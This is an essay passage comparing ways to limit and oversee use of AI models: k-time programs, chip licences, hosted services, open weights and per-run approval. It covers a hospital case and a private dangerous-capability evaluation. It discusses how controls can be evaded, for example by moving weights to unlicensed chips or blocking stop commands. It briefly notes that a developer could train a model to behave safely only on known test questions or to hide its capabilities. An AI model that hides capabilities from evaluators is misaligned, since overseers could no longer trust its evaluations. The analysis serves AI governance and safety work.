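The LessWrong post *Crypto-fed Computation* proposes chips that need a steady supply of cryptographic keys. In one version, the manufacturer builds a list of hashes into each chip. A secret number that matches one of the hashes unlocks a certain amount of computation, and the chip then erases that entry so that nobody can use the number again. Without new keys, the chip slows down or stops. In another version, the chip has to spend digital coins to continue.

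A commenter called this "exactly one of the proposed use-cases" for k-time programs and linked to the paper by Almashaqbeh and colleagues. Both ideas use single-use secrets and set a fixed limit. But the paper proposes limiting how often someone can run a particular model, while crypto-fed chips and chip licences limit how much computation a device can do, whatever program it runs.

Suppose Bob has a model's weights and a licensed chip. If he makes his software twice as fast, he gets twice as many answers from the same licence. He can also use the licence to train a different model. If he has another chip that doesn't need a licence, he can move the weights to it and run the model without limit. The post acknowledges that people who want to avoid control could use other hardware.

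A k-time program has the opposite gap. It limits how often Bob can run one model, whichever suitable hardware he uses, but he can run or train as many other models as he likes on the same hardware.

### The methods side by side

| | k-time program | Hosted service | Open weights | Chip licence | Approval for every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the inputs | Only the user | User and provider | Only the user | Only the user | Only the user; the owner gets a hash |
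| Works offline | Usually | No | Yes | Until the licence runs out | Only for inputs approved in advance |
| What the owner can monitor | Nothing | All use | Nothing | The licence issuer can track computation | Number and timing of approvals |
| Ending access | Not before k runs | At once | Not possible | When current licences run out | By refusing new approvals |
| Correcting a fault | New program, but the old one still works | At once, for everyone | New version, but the old one still works | Doesn't affect the model | New version, and no approvals for the old one |
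| What has to be secure or trustworthy | The part that enforces the limit | The provider | Nothing, since there is no limit to enforce | The chip and the licence issuer | The check inside the model, and the owner |
| Owner's cost per run | Paid in advance; very high with garbling, low with an enclave | Running the model | None | None for the model's owner | One signature |

The table describes each method when it works as intended. The k-time column also assumes that the program sends nothing back. A pay-per-use program, like the one Liu and colleagues designed, can report its total use, but only if Bob cooperates. Some ways of enforcing the limit, such as public ledgers and cloud lockboxes, require a connection even though the model's owner takes no part.

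### Privacy and the power to intervene

The hospital in the previous section received 5,500 runs and drafted 20 letters a day. Suppose that after 50 working days, the owner discovers that the model sometimes leaves a patient's allergies out of a letter. An owner who hosted the model could replace it for all customers that day. But the hospital has used only 1,000 of its runs, so the old program can keep writing faulty letters for another 225 working days. The owner can warn the hospital and send a new program, but can't disable the old one.

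The owner could instead deliver 500 runs at a time, so that a faulty program would last at most 25 working days. This reduces the risk, but the hospital then has to contact the owner about every five weeks, and the owner can cut the hospital off by refusing to send the next package.

A remote stop command wouldn't solve the problem because whoever has the device can block it, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires unless renewed. A k-time program with such a licence would need further contact to keep working.

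Petrie and colleagues also warn against permanently approving a model, because people may discover its dangers long after its release. The owner of a k-time program takes that risk with every run it delivers, while a provider that hosts its model can respond to a new danger or to a pattern of misuse across many accounts.

But a provider who can intervene has a lot of power over the user. Cheng and colleagues object that the owner of a hosted model can filter inputs, alter answers or replace the model without the user's consent. A hospital may not be allowed to send patient records to an outside company, and a bank may not want to reveal which transactions it considers suspicious. A provider's logs can also leak. With a k-time program, the provider never receives the customer's prompts, so it cannot leak them, and the customer keeps using the same model it tested.

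Sometimes the user needs access that nobody can withdraw. Petrie and colleagues imagine a country with a lead in AI letting another country run its models on special chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that supervises it. The second country would get permanent, private use of the models but couldn't copy them, change them or remove their safeguards. The proposal doesn't need a fixed number of runs. It does need access that lasts through a dispute, because the second country would have little reason to depend on chips that the leading country could switch off.

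Whether a k-time program makes a model's release safer depends mostly on what the owner would do otherwise. An owner who would have published the weights gives up no oversight, since open weights can't be monitored or recalled either, and gains a limit on the number of runs and a way to stop users from retraining the model. But choosing a k-time program over a hosted service means giving up a great deal of oversight.

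How much a use limit helps also depends on the kind of misuse. A scam that needs a million personalised messages can't generate enough of them with k = 1,000. If a single answer is enough to cause serious harm, no useful value of k prevents it, and the owner has to rely on the filters in the program.

### 10,000 private runs for an evaluator

Suppose a developer wants an outside evaluator to test an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. The evaluator needs 10,000 runs and wants to keep the questions secret. As Petrie and colleagues explain, a developer who knew the questions could train the model to behave safely only on those questions, or to hide what it can do.

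A hosted service is the easiest option. At ten seconds per answer, the test would take about 28 hours. But the developer could read all the questions. It would also know which account belonged to the evaluator, so it could give that account a more cautious model or end access after bad results. However, hosting would let the developer act immediately if someone stole the evaluator's password.

If the developer handed over the weights, the evaluator would have full privacy and could retrain the model to look for abilities that the model normally refuses to use, which a k-time program doesn't allow. But nothing would limit the evaluator to 10,000 runs, and a single leak could make the model permanently public. A chip licence wouldn't help much, because it would limit the evaluator's computing time without protecting the weights.

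If the developer had to approve every run, it would receive 10,000 hashes. It could hash the questions from well-known tests and look for matches, so the evaluator would need to add random data to each question before hashing it. The developer could still stop approving questions halfway through.

A k-time program would keep the questions private and guarantee all 10,000 runs. A garbled version is out of the question. By the earlier estimate for a model with 7 billion weights, it would take up 500 exabytes and need 160 million one-time memories. An enclave is the only realistic choice, and the two sides would have to agree on several things:

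- **Where the machine is.** Because of the physical attacks on enclaves, a data centre that both sides trust would be safer than the evaluator's office.
- **Which model is inside.** The evaluator can't inspect the weights. The developer could publish a hash of them before the test, and the enclave could confirm that it had loaded weights with the same hash. Anyone with authorised access to the released model could later check whether it was the one tested.
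- **What counts as a run.** If a run is one answer, 10,000 runs are enough to ask 500 questions 20 times each. But an AI agent might need 100 answers to attempt one hacking task, which leaves only 100 attempts.
- **What happens if something goes wrong.** If a thief gained control of the machine after 4,000 runs, the developer couldn't cancel the other 6,000. Delivering 1,000 runs at a time would reduce the possible loss, but it would also let the developer end the test early.

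The developer and the evaluator could also put the questions and the grading software inside the enclave and release only the final score. Petrie and colleagues report that a prototype of such a test already exists. The developer wouldn't see the questions, and the evaluator wouldn't see the weights or the answers. However, the evaluator couldn't read an answer to find out why the model failed or whether the software had graded it correctly.

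A limit on the number of tests would still be useful, because the evaluator could run many one-question tests and work out the answers from the scores. But if each test returned only "pass" or "fail", the evaluator would learn at most 10,000 bits from 10,000 tests, whereas a single 500-token answer can contain up to 8,000 bits.
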